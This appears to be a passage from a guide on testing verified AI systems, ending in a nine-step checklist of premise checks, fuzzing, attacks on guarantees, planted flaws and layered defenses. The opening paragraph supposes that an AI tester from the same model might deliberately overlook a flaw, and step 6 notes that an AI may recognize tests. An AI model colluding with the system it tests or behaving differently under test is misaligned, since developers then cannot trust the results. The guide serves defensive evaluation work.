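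The tester can also be an AI, as in the lean-zip test. If it comes from the same model as the system it tests, the two may have the same blind spots, or the tester might even deliberately overlook a flaw. A developer should include people and at least one model from another company among the testers, and should plant flaws to check the AI testers too.

### A checklist

The order below puts cheap checks first, because a failure there makes the expensive ones pointless.

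1. Write the theorem in plain language, list every premise and put a rough probability on the failure of each one. Include the code outside the verification boundary, the hardware and the people with access.

2. Turn as many premises as possible into automatic checks that run after every change. Comparing a declared sensitivity with a measured one is a good model, because it takes two runs and shows where the mistake is.

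3. Confirm that the deployed system is the one in the theorem. Compare settings, library versions and shortcuts taken for speed, such as shuffling.

4. Fuzz the unproved code that handles input from outsiders, then the runtime and libraries underneath the proved code. Compare the whole system with an independent version wherever one exists.

5. Attack the guarantee itself from the outside, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Choose the attack in trial runs, then discard those results and measure again. Report the best attack's result next to the proved limit, even if it stays below the limit.

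6. Have somebody who isn't on the test team plant flaws of each kind, and use the share that the testers find to estimate the catch rate. Lower the estimate for any test that the AI may recognize.

7. Add a layer that relies on different premises from the proof, and make sure that either layer can block an action alone. List everything the layers share, including servers, data, passwords and underlying models, and test that list again from step 4.

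8. Recalculate the doubt about each premise. If the total is still too high for the harm at stake, narrow what the system is allowed to do or don't deploy it.

9. Start again from step 2 when the code, the hardware or the model changes, and repeat the attacks when a more capable AI becomes available to carry them out.
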